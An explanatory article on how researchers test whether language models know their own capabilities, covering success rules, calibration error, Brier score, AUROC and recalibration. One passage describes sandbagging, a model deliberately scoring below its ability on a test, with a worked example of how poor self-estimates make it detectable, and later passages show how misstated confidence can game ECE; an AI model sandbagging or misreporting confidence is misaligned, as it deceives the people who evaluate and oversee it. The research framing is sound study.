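# Measuring how well AI systems know their own capabilities

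## What does a test of capability self-knowledge compare?

Capability self-knowledge is the degree to which a system's estimates of its own success match its actual success. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will attempt almost any task that a user can put into words, from translating a letter to repairing software. Nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what such a model can do, so researchers have begun to ask models how likely they are to succeed at a given task.

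A test of capability self-knowledge compares a model's estimate of its success on a task with the outcome of its attempt. The estimate is usually a probability, which researchers call the model's confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model for the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had it write the programs to see whether they worked. A cruder version asks for a yes or no prediction. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of models' cognitive abilities, a prediction counts as accurate if the model predicts success and then answers correctly, or predicts failure and then fails. A weak model can therefore get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and predicting each failure.

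### The outcome depends on the rules of the test

The outcome in this comparison is not easy to determine, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If a model solves a problem in two of five attempts, it is unclear whether that counts as being able to solve it.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, use two rules that give opposite answers here. Under any-correct, one correct attempt in five is enough, so the model counts as able. Under majority-correct it needs three, so the same model with the same five attempts counts as unable. The confidence that the model ought to state moves with the rule. If every attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, the arithmetic comes out like this:

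| What counts as success | Verdict on 2 correct out of 5 | Accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt is correct | Depends on which attempt | 40% |
| Any-correct: at least 1 of 5 | Able | 92% |
| Majority-correct: at least 3 of 5 | Unable | 32% |

A model that states 40% is exactly right about a single attempt, far too modest about any-correct and somewhat overconfident about majority-correct.

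Yang and colleagues apply the any-correct rule to maths problems with open answers, because a model will rarely guess an exact answer, and the majority-correct rule to multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is more likely. Philosophers have a similar worry about luck. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) is a person who rolls a six with a fair die. The person was able to roll it in the thin sense that it happened, but had no control over the result. A majority rule screens out some lucky successes, but not all.

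The number of attempts is also part of the definition. Under any-correct, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of counting as able if it gets five attempts, and an 88% chance if it gets twenty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids the cut-off. It takes the fraction of correct answers as the true value, so two out of five is 0.4. This keeps information that is lost in an able/unable label, but it needs many samples, because five attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

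Attempts, pass marks, tools and time are all part of what researchers call the protocol, the full set of conditions under which the model works. For a set of software-repair tasks, Barkan and colleagues define success as finishing within 70 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a program. They chose that limit so that it would rarely be the reason a model failed. With a limit of ten, the same models would presumably have failed more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She still has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability to do it there and then. A model that writes good code but has no means of running it is in a similar position. If the model estimates its general ability and the test measures a specific one, the estimate and the result will disagree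 even when the estimate was reasonable. The prompt therefore has to state the conditions of the attempt, or some of the apparent error in the model's estimate will be due to the test.

It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Yang and colleagues varied the number of attempts and the pass mark, and models they had trained to assess themselves did about equally well throughout. So a finding need not depend on one rule, even though the rule changes what a stated 40% should mean.

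### Before, during and after the attempt

In-advance confidence is the estimate a model gives before it starts a task. Anyone deciding whether to start the task needs this estimate. After-the-fact confidence is the estimate the model gives once it has produced its answer. On a task with many steps, a model can also revise its estimate along the way. In the software-repair tests, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every tool call and a last one after the model submitted its work.

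The model has different evidence at each point. Before the attempt, it should have only the task description. But a reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it replies, could solve a short programming task completely before stating its "in-advance" estimate. Barkan and colleagues prevented this by allowing no hidden working on the short tasks. The estimate is then a real forecast, but it comes from a model without the hidden working it normally uses, and they count this as a significant limitation.

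During an attempt, a model's confidence can be right for reasons that have little to do with insight. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment, and separates three things their confidence may reflect: how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, and how close the episode is to its end. Only the second amounts to foresight about the attempt. Position in the episode is also very informative. In two of the paper's three environments, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the confidence of a model trained for the purpose.

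Once a model has written an answer, it can check that answer as it would check a stranger's. Kadavath and colleagues observe that whether a given answer is correct is a question about the world, even if the model wrote the answer itself. Accurate confidence ratings given after answering may therefore reflect the model's skill at checking more than any knowledge of its own limits.

### Single items, domains and combined tasks

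An estimate can concern one item ("Will this model solve this equation?") or a whole domain ("What share of these physics questions will it answer correctly?"). *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items. On that view, one failed item doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or an error in the software that extracts the answer from the model's reply. Item-level estimates are still worth collecting because users ask about one task at a time, but researchers need many items, or repeated attempts at each, to judge whether the estimates are accurate.

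When a task combines several skills, a model may know how well it does each part and still misjudge how well it will do the whole. If a task takes five independent steps and a model gets each of them right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only 59% of the time. A model might also correctly predict that it will fail but be wrong about which step will cause the failure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, describes a way to separate the steps. It measures success on a task in three conditions: with no help, with the correct results of the prerequisite tasks supplied, and with false results supplied. For example, if a model is much better at totaling the bars in a chart once it has the height of each bar, its difficulty was in reading the chart rather than in adding. These conditions measure ability rather than self-knowledge,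 but the results for the dependent step, here the adding, could be compared with the model's own estimate of how well it would do that step.

### Knowing a fact, knowing that one knows it, and knowing that one can do something

A model that answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia knows a fact, at least in the everyday sense. To know that it knows the fact, it must also give high confidence on this question and lower confidence on questions it would get wrong. A model can have low confidence in a correct answer or high confidence in an invented one. Kadavath and colleagues distinguish asking whether an answer is correct, which is a question about the world, from asking whether the model knows the answer, which is a question about the model. They caution that a model may have learned only how hard a question is in general.

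Knowing that one can carry out a task is different again, because a task such as repairing a large program takes a series of actions, any of which can go wrong, rather than the recall of a fact. Philosophers disagree over whether knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one case from that debate, in which a retired ski instructor can still teach others to ski but can no longer ski down the slope. A model might likewise explain a procedure correctly but make mistakes in following it. A test of capability self-knowledge doesn't need to settle the debate. It compares the model's estimate of its chance of completing a task with what happens when it tries.

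Capability self-knowledge is different from knowing facts about oneself. A model may give the name of its developer, or the date its training data end, because those facts were in its training text or its instructions. Such facts belong to situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. A model could get all of them right and still have no idea how often the code it writes works. Barkan and colleagues treat research on such facts as separate from their own.

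Predicting how one will behave is also different from judging what one can do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including tests of whether they would give in to a user's pushback or misuse a tool. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.04, or at 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. When the models were asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The predictions apparently reflected a rough theory of AI assistants and little knowledge of the particular model. The result shows how a model's prediction about itself can be partly right without drawing on anything specific to that model. It doesn't show that models are equally poor at judging what they can do, because it concerns what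 they tend to do.

### Matching the rate and picking the right tasks

Estimates can agree with outcomes in more than one way. Calibration is agreement between confidence and success rate. A well-calibrated model completes 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks the model completes from those it fails. A model that solves 60% of a set of tasks and states 60% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated on that set but has no discrimination. A model that states 99% for each success and 95% for each failure has perfect discrimination but is poorly calibrated, because it fails every task to which it gives 95%.

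A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still misjudge many of them individually. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. One trained version chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems in the test and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its individual decisions were wrong because it kept some problems it could not solve and delegated others that it could. Attempting every problem would have produced only about 18% wrong decisions. The model's choices did carry some information, since random choices at the same rate would have been wrong about 29% of the time.

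A model's choice to solve or delegate a task is a behavioural measure of self-knowledge, while its stated probability of success is a verbal one. Barkan and colleagues collected both kinds of measure in one experiment, offering models contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. A model that maximises its average winnings should accept whenever its estimated chance of success is above 50%, so acceptance gives some indication of its confidence. But a refusal may come from caution about losses as well as from low confidence.

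### Deciding when to answer, ask for help or act

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that users can adjust how far they rely on a model's advice only if the model conveys how uncertain it is. In agents, a model's estimate of its own capability can also control what happens next. Hathidara envisions a signal at each step for whether the agent should carry on, check its work or hand over to a human.

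The same knowledge would help a system plan around its own limits, for good or harmful ends. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent that carries out a cyberattack on someone's instructions. A failed action can expose the attack, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more dangerous. They also consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its true ability. Suppose a model is aiming for 50 out of 100 on a test, estimates that it can solve 90 of the questions, but can really solve only 60. If it tries to answer 50 of those 90 correctly and deliberately fails the rest, it will get about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues think an undershoot of this kind would probably be large enough to detect in the models they tested. A model with accurate estimates would score much closer to 50.

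## How do calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC work?

Several scores reduce a list of confidences and outcomes to one number, and they can rank the same systems in different orders. Suppose three systems attempt the same ten tasks and solve the same six, but state different confidences. System A gives 0.6 for every task. System B gives 0.9 for the six tasks it solves and 0.7 for the four it fails. System C gives 0.95 for every task.

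### Overconfidence and calibration error

The simplest score is a signed gap:

overconfidence = mean confidence − success rate

A's gap is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and C's is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. B's mean confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.82, so its gap is 0.22. A negative gap would mean underconfidence. The signed gap can hide errors because those in opposite directions offset each other. For example, B's confidence is 0.1 too low on the tasks it solves and 0.7 too high on the tasks it fails.

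Expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling. Researchers sort the tasks into groups of similar confidence, which they call bins. In each bin they take the gap between mean confidence and success rate, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |pₖ − sₖ|

Here n is the number of tasks, nₖ the number in bin k, pₖ the mean confidence in that bin and sₖ its success rate. With ten bins of equal width, B's two confidence values fall in different bins. The 0.9 bin has six tasks and a success rate of 1, so its gap is 0.1. The 0.7 bin has four tasks and a success rate of 0, so its gap is 0.7. B's ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. A and C each use a single bin and have ECEs of 0 and 0.35 respectively.

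Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (pₖ − sₖ)² )

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. C stays at 0.35, but B rises to √(0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.49) = 0.45. So B is slightly better calibrated than C by ECE but clearly worse by the RMS version. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) uses squares because extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm in applications. Kadavath and colleagues report both measures, and note that the RMS version has a sounder theoretical basis but is used in fewer papers.

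A is calibrated but does not discriminate, and it can achieve this using only its overall success rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecast that always repeats the historical frequency of an event is calibrated by construction. For example, someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be right about the average, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

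### How the bins change the result

B's ECE of 0.34 depends on the bins. With three equal-width bins, both 0.7 and 0.9 fall in the top bin, which has a mean confidence of 0.82 and a success rate of 0.6. The ECE then drops to 0.22, the same as the signed gap. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because merging only allows more errors to cancel.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If each task has its own bin, the success rate in each bin can only be 0 or 1. A's gap is then 0.4 on each success and 0.6 on each failure, which gives an ECE of 0.48. C's ECE is 0.41 and B's is still 0.34. A now looks like the worst calibrated of the three systems, even though its answers haven't changed.

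Some researchers fix the number of tasks in each bin instead of its width. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. When many confidences are identical, this method doesn't determine which task goes in which bin. Suppose we split A's ten tasks, which all have a confidence of 0.6, into two bins of five. If each bin gets three successes, the ECE is 0. If one bin gets five successes and the other gets one, the ECE is 0.4. The result may depend on the order in which the tasks were stored.

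Ties like these are common when language models state their confidence in words or numbers, because they tend to use a few round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Most of the model's stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. A change of that size would turn an ECE of 0.10 into about 0.11. It could reverse the ranking of two systems with similar ECEs, but it wouldn't hide the difference between a good system and a terrible one.

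Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that bins with equal numbers of predictions estimate calibration error more accurately than bins of equal width. They modelled the simulations on image classifiers, whose confidences vary almost continuously, so this may not hold for a chatbot that mostly answers "95". They also propose adding bins for as long as the success rate never falls from one bin to the next. For each of ten image classifiers, they compared three methods of correcting the model's confidence to see which worked best. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and their version did so for seven.

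*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error without bins by training a separate classifier to predict the outcome from the stated confidence. For the ordinary, unsquared error, the classifier only has to identify whether the success rate at each confidence level is above or below the stated confidence, not the exact rate. Getting this wrong at some level distorts the estimate in proportion to the gap between the success rate and the stated confidence at that level.

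### Small samples and confidence intervals

Even a perfectly calibrated system will usually have an ECE above zero. Roelofs and colleagues simulated such a system a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time, and the measured error was systematically large. Chance moves the success rate in each bin a little above or below its true value, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error.

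Suppose System A's true chance of success is exactly 0.6 on every task. In a new set of ten tasks, it will solve exactly six only about a quarter of the time, and its ECE will average 0.12 even with a single bin. With 100 tasks the average falls to about 0.04, and with 1,000 to about 0.01. Using more bins raises the average, because each bin has fewer tasks. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the bound on the estimation error shrinks at the same rate. Eight times as many tasks would therefore double the best number of bins and halve the bound.

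A confidence interval shows roughly how much a score might change with a different sample. One common way to compute it is the bootstrap. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, draws 2,000 random samples from the original trials, allowing repeats, recalculates the score for each sample and reports the range that covers the middle 95%. For A's ten tasks and a single bin, this gives an ECE interval from 0 to 0.3, so A's perfect score is weak evidence of good calibration. The bootstrap also doesn't remove ECE's upward bias, because every resample adds its own chance deviations. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops an interval for the squared error instead. Its estimate leaves out any bin with fewer than two predictions, because miscalibration can't be separated from chance there. If a system is miscalibrated, grouping unequal confidences in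 one bin still leaves some bias in the estimate.

Ten tasks are still enough to answer some questions about calibration. If B's 0.7 were accurate, B would fail all four tasks at that level less than 1% of the time, so it is almost certainly overconfident there. Its 0.9 is harder to judge. If that were accurate, B would succeed on all six tasks about 53% of the time, so six successes give little reason to suspect that it is wrong.

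### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by comparing each confidence directly with its outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a system that always states 0.5 scores 0.25. The three systems come out as follows:

- A: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- B: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.202
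- C: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

B beats A, but not by much, considering that B separates its successes from its failures perfectly and A can't separate them at all. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives it as:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (pₖ − sₖ)²
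- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × (sₖ − s)²
- uncertainty = s × (1 − s)

The plain s is the success rate over all tasks, here 0.6. Reliability is the square of the RMS calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rates at different confidence levels differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system succeeds.

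| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.202 |
| C | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |

B has the highest resolution possible at this success rate, but its poor calibration cancels most of the benefit to its Brier score. C has zero resolution, like A, and its overconfidence worsens its score further.

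*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the split in two steps. It first groups the tasks by stated confidence and shows that the average squared distance between confidence and outcome is the sum of two parts. One is the average squared distance between each task's confidence and its group's success rate, which is the reliability term, and the other is the average variance of outcomes within the groups. It then uses the law of total variance to rewrite the variance within groups as the total variance of the outcomes (uncertainty) minus the variance between groups (resolution). Each of B's groups contains only successes or only failures, so the variance within groups is zero and the total variance of 0.24 is all between groups.

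*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) recounts another reading, which needs only Brier scores. Replacing each of B's confidences with the success rate at that level, so that 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.7 becomes 0, lowers B's Brier score from 0.202 to 0. This drop is the reliability term, the amount that B's miscalibrated confidences add to its score. A system that always states the base rate of 0.6 scores 0.24, and the resolution is the difference between that score and B's corrected score of 0.

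Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its resolution is greater than its reliability term, because otherwise a constant forecast at the base rate would do better. In his example, an event has one of six equally likely probabilities, from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.1. The forecaster reports the first five correctly but says 1 whenever the true probability is 0.55. The resolution is 0.029 and the reliability term is 0.034, so this one exaggeration makes the forecasts worse overall than saying 0.3 every time.

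Resolution doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with success or failure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) considers a predictor that gets everything backwards. On the ten tasks here, it would give 0 to each success and 1 to each failure. Its resolution would be 0.24, the maximum, because its confidence perfectly separates successes from failures. But its reliability term and Brier score would both be 1.

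The total Brier score needs no bins, but splitting it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty does if the confidences vary continuously. Putting B's tasks in one bin gives a reliability of 0.048 and a resolution of 0. With the uncertainty of 0.24, they add up to 0.288 instead of the actual Brier score of 0.202, because the split ignores differences in confidence within the bin. Small samples also distort the terms. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts, the usual estimates of reliability and resolution were both too high by about 0.003 on average, roughly a tenth of their true values. A standard correction removed most of this bias.

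Brier scores are hard to compare between systems with different success rates. A system that solves one task in twenty and always states 0.05 scores 0.0475, close to the perfect score of 0, even though it can't identify which task it will solve. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with small models on arithmetic and programming problems. The models failed nearly every time, so they could get a low Brier score and good calibration by always predicting failure.

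Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of forecast situations. Tests of capability self-knowledge rarely meet this condition, because even when every model gets the same tasks, each predicts its own success, so the events differ. The Brier skill score, 1 − Brier / uncertainty, partly corrects for this by measuring improvement over a constant forecast at the system's own success rate. A scores 0, B scores 0.16 and C scores −0.51. Skill scores of this kind can, however, give a forecaster a reason to misreport, although for the Brier skill score the advantage of doing so becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

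### AUROC as a ranking probability

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. B gives the success a higher confidence in all 24, so its AUROC is 1.0. A and C each give both tasks in every pair the same confidence, so both get 12/24 = 0.5, the value expected from guessing. If B had given one of its successes 0.7 instead of 0.9, that task would tie with all four failures. B would then have 20 correct pairs and 4 ties, for an AUROC of (20 + 4 × 0.5)/24 = 0.92.

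AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that comes from signal detection. Cacioli describes how to draw it for confidence by plotting the hit rate (the share of correct answers with confidence above a cut-off) against the false-alarm rate (the share of incorrect answers above it) as the cut-off moves. For the altered version of B, five of the six successes and none of the failures are above a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9, and all the successes and failures are above a lower one. The area under the line through these points is again 0.92.

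AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. B would have the same perfect AUROC if it gave 0.02 to its successes and 0.01 to its failures. B's confidences discriminate perfectly but are poorly calibrated, so a user who took its 0.7 at face value would expect success on tasks that it always fails. In real systems, too, one property can improve more than the other. When Kadavath and colleagues showed models worked examples before asking them to judge their own answers, the examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

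AUROC is undefined for a system that solves everything or nothing. It is also unreliable when one outcome is rare, because a thousand successes and five failures make 5,000 pairs but still include only five failures. A bootstrap interval can understate this uncertainty. Every resample of B's tasks that contains both outcomes has an AUROC of exactly 1.0, so the interval has zero width. Shuffling the confidences among the tasks is more informative here. A random shuffle has a 1 in 210 chance of putting B's six higher values on exactly the six successes, so luck is an unlikely explanation. AUROC also tends to vary with how well a system does the task, so some researchers prefer measures of metacognitive efficiency.

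### Why the Brier score encourages honest reports and ECE does not

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one it gets by stating its true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery developed the general theory, but a little algebra is enough for the Brier score. If the true chance of success is p and the system reports q, its expected score is:

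p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The system has no control over p × (1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is smallest when q = p, so only an honest report minimizes the expected score. With p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected score of 0.24 and a report of 0.95 has an expected score of 0.3625. These are the same scores that A and C received.

The squaring is essential because scoring the plain distance between confidence and outcome would reward overconfidence. If the true probability is 0.6, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.48, while a report of 1 lowers it to 0.40. A system would therefore get the best expected score by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not.

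ECE has a different weakness in that it can favour vagueness. Suppose a system knows that it has a 0.9 chance of success on five tasks and a 0.3 chance on the other five. If it reports those numbers honestly, its ECE will average 0.15 over repeated sets of ten tasks, because each value has only five outcomes behind it and chance deviations are large. If it reports 0.6 every time, the average falls to 0.09, so withholding what it knows improves its calibration score. The expected Brier score worsens, from 0.15 for the honest reports to 0.24 for the constant one.

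*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a predictor that reports the true probabilities gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, while one that always predicts 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks as the sample grows. This can happen when nearly every true probability is a different number, so each prediction is compared with only one outcome.

A system that makes predictions one after another can also lower its ECE by misstating its confidence. Suppose it honestly states 0.5 on ten tasks and solves six, then meets two tasks it is certain to fail. Honestly stating 0 for both would leave the earlier discrepancy in place. If it states 0.5 instead, it has solved six of the twelve tasks it gave that confidence, and its ECE is exactly 0. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses a similar strategy to show that ECE doesn't encourage truthful reports.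 It also proves that in the sequential setting no measure can be perfectly truthful while meeting two basic requirements for a calibration measure, though approximately truthful ones exist.

Truthfulness is easier to achieve when all the predictions come in one batch. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that a squared form of the binned error is truthful, provided the bins don't depend on the outcomes. Its expected value separates into systematic error, which honest reports minimise, and sampling noise.

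Training a model to lower its ECE, or choosing between models by ECE, can favour a model that gives 0.6 as its confidence in every answer. Most language models aren't optimised for ECE, so a stated confidence is not in itself a sign of gaming the metric.

### What calibration and discrimination are worth in a decision

Suppose a system earns r for each success, loses c for each failure and gets nothing if it declines. With a probability of success p, the expected gain from attempting the task is p × r − (1 − p) × c. This is positive when:

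p > c / (r + c)

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, the threshold for attempting a task is 0.75. A declines everything and earns 0. B attempts the six tasks it rated 0.9, declines the four it rated 0.7 and earns 6. C attempts all ten, gains 6 and loses 12, and ends with −6. A avoids C's losses because it is calibrated, but a system needs discrimination to earn a positive score.

When the reward and penalty are both 1, as in the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered, the threshold drops to 0.5. Every confidence in the example is above 0.5, so all three systems attempt every task and earn 2. B's perfect ranking doesn't help it here, because it gives a confidence of 0.7 even to the tasks it fails. If B learns from past results that it always succeeds when its confidence is 0.9 and always fails when it is 0.7, it can again choose the right six tasks and earn 6.

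| System | Earnings, r = 1, c = 3 | The same after rescaling | Earnings, r = c = 1 | The same after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | −6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B did well in the version with the higher penalty partly by luck, because the threshold lay between its two values. This is true for any penalty between about 2.3 and 9 times the reward. With a smaller penalty B attempts too much, and with a larger one it declines everything.

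If r + c is fixed at 1, so that the threshold equals c, the Brier score is twice the average loss from these decisions over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The loss is c for attempting a task that fails and r for declining one that would have succeeded. B makes no mistakes at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 but makes some at all the others, which is why its Brier score is only a little better than A's. If an application's rewards and penalties are already known, calculating the earnings directly is more informative than averaging over thresholds the application will never use.

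Which of two models is better can also depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Cacioli imagines one model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%, and another that is right 80% of the time but states 95% when right and 60% when wrong. The constant model has the better ECE, and Cacioli concludes that ECE rewards the wrong model. That conclusion holds for some penalties but not others. If a right answer earns 1 point and each model decides whether to answer by taking its stated confidence at face value, the 80% model scores higher for penalties between 1.5 and 19, because it declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. With a penalty of 1, both models answer everything, and the constant model scores higher because it is right more often.

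### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a system's confidences using its past results. Histogram binning, the most direct method, replaces each confidence with the success rate of earlier tasks in the same bin, so C's 0.95 becomes 0.6. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T. For a single probability, it divides the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T, so a T above 1 pulls the confidence toward 0.5.

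A T of about 7.3 would turn C's 0.95 into 0.6. No value of T can correct B's confidences, because B fails every task that it rates at 0.7, and a confidence of 0.7 stays above 0.5 at any T. B needs a method that can also shift its confidences downward. Temperature scaling can work well when a model's confidences are merely too extreme. Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. These models at first looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

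No such method can give A or C discrimination, because a rule that uses only the stated confidence must treat tasks with the same confidence alike. Ten identical values remain identical, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. A rule that always preserves the order of the confidences leaves every system's AUROC unchanged. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, observe that poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with no discrimination is entirely uninformative. A user who has seen enough of B's results can learn to read its 0.7 correctly. With A, the user would need other information about each task.

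Recalibration also needs enough past results. B's corrected values of 1 and 0 come from the same ten tasks on which it then scores a perfect 6, so that score is optimistic. A system that succeeds 53% of the time would still fail four tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so four failures can't establish that B's success rate is 0 when it reports 0.7. Researchers therefore fit the correction on one set of tasks and test it on another. Even a correction that passes this test can fail if the tasks later change. If A is well calibrated at 0.6 but moves to harder tasks and solves only 30% of them, the same 0.6 is overconfident by 0.3.

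## Does a good score show self-knowledge or only a sense of difficulty?

A model can get a perfect AUROC without any self-knowledge. Suppose every system solves the same half of the tasks in a test and fails the rest. A model that gives high confidence to the easy half and low confidence to the hard half will rank every success above every failure. Any other model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones would predict the first model's results equally well.

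Most tests also contain contested tasks, which some systems solve and others don't, and their share changes the score. Take a model that solves all the easy tasks, none of the hard ones and half of the contested ones, in a test with as many easy tasks as hard ones. It gives 0.9 to easy tasks and 0.1 to hard ones. It can't tell which contested tasks it will solve, so it gives them all 0.5. Every pair of a success and a failure comes out in the right order unless both tasks are contested, in which case they tie. If contested tasks make up a share d of the test, the ties make up d² of the pairs, so:

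AUROC = 1 − d²/2

The table compares this model with one that has some self-knowledge, enough to rank 80% of the contested pairs correctly.

| Share of contested tasks | AUROC, sense of difficulty only | AUROC with some self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first model's score falls from 0.98 to 0.68 because the test changed, even though the model knows as much as before. When only a fifth of the tasks are contested, self-knowledge adds about 0.01 to the score, which most tests are too small to detect.

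AUROC also can't show whether a model knows how good it is overall, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Out of 100 tasks, a weak model might solve the easiest 30 and a strong one the easiest 70. If both state confidences that fall evenly from 1 to 0 as the tasks get harder, both get an AUROC of 1.0. But their average confidence is 0.5, which is 0.2 too high for the weak model and 0.2 too low for the strong one.

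For many purposes a sense of difficulty is enough. A user who wants to know which answers to check doesn't need to know whether other models would have got the same ones wrong. Self-knowledge matters more when a model has to decide whether to hand a task to another system, because handing it over only helps if the other system would succeed where the model fails.

### Comparing a model with outside predictors

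One control is to have a second model predict the first model's successes. If the second model predicts them as well as the first model does, the first model's confidence gives no evidence of self-knowledge. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried this with two models of similar size, Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a narrow set of examples) to predict which MMLU questions it would answer correctly and which the other model would.

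When the predictor could see the answer as well as the question, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which makes it better at spotting wrong answers. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, and Llama gets 78.3%. When the researchers hid the answers to remove this advantage, Llama predicted its own results correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama succeeds about 78% of the time. A predictor that forecast success for every question would have done about as well as either model.

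Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models. When it predicted whether its own answers were correct, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.84 when they trained it only on its own results. Some of the improvement may come from getting better at checking answers, since both versions could see the answers and the one trained on eight models had about eight times as many examples. But most of what it learned seems to apply to any model. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

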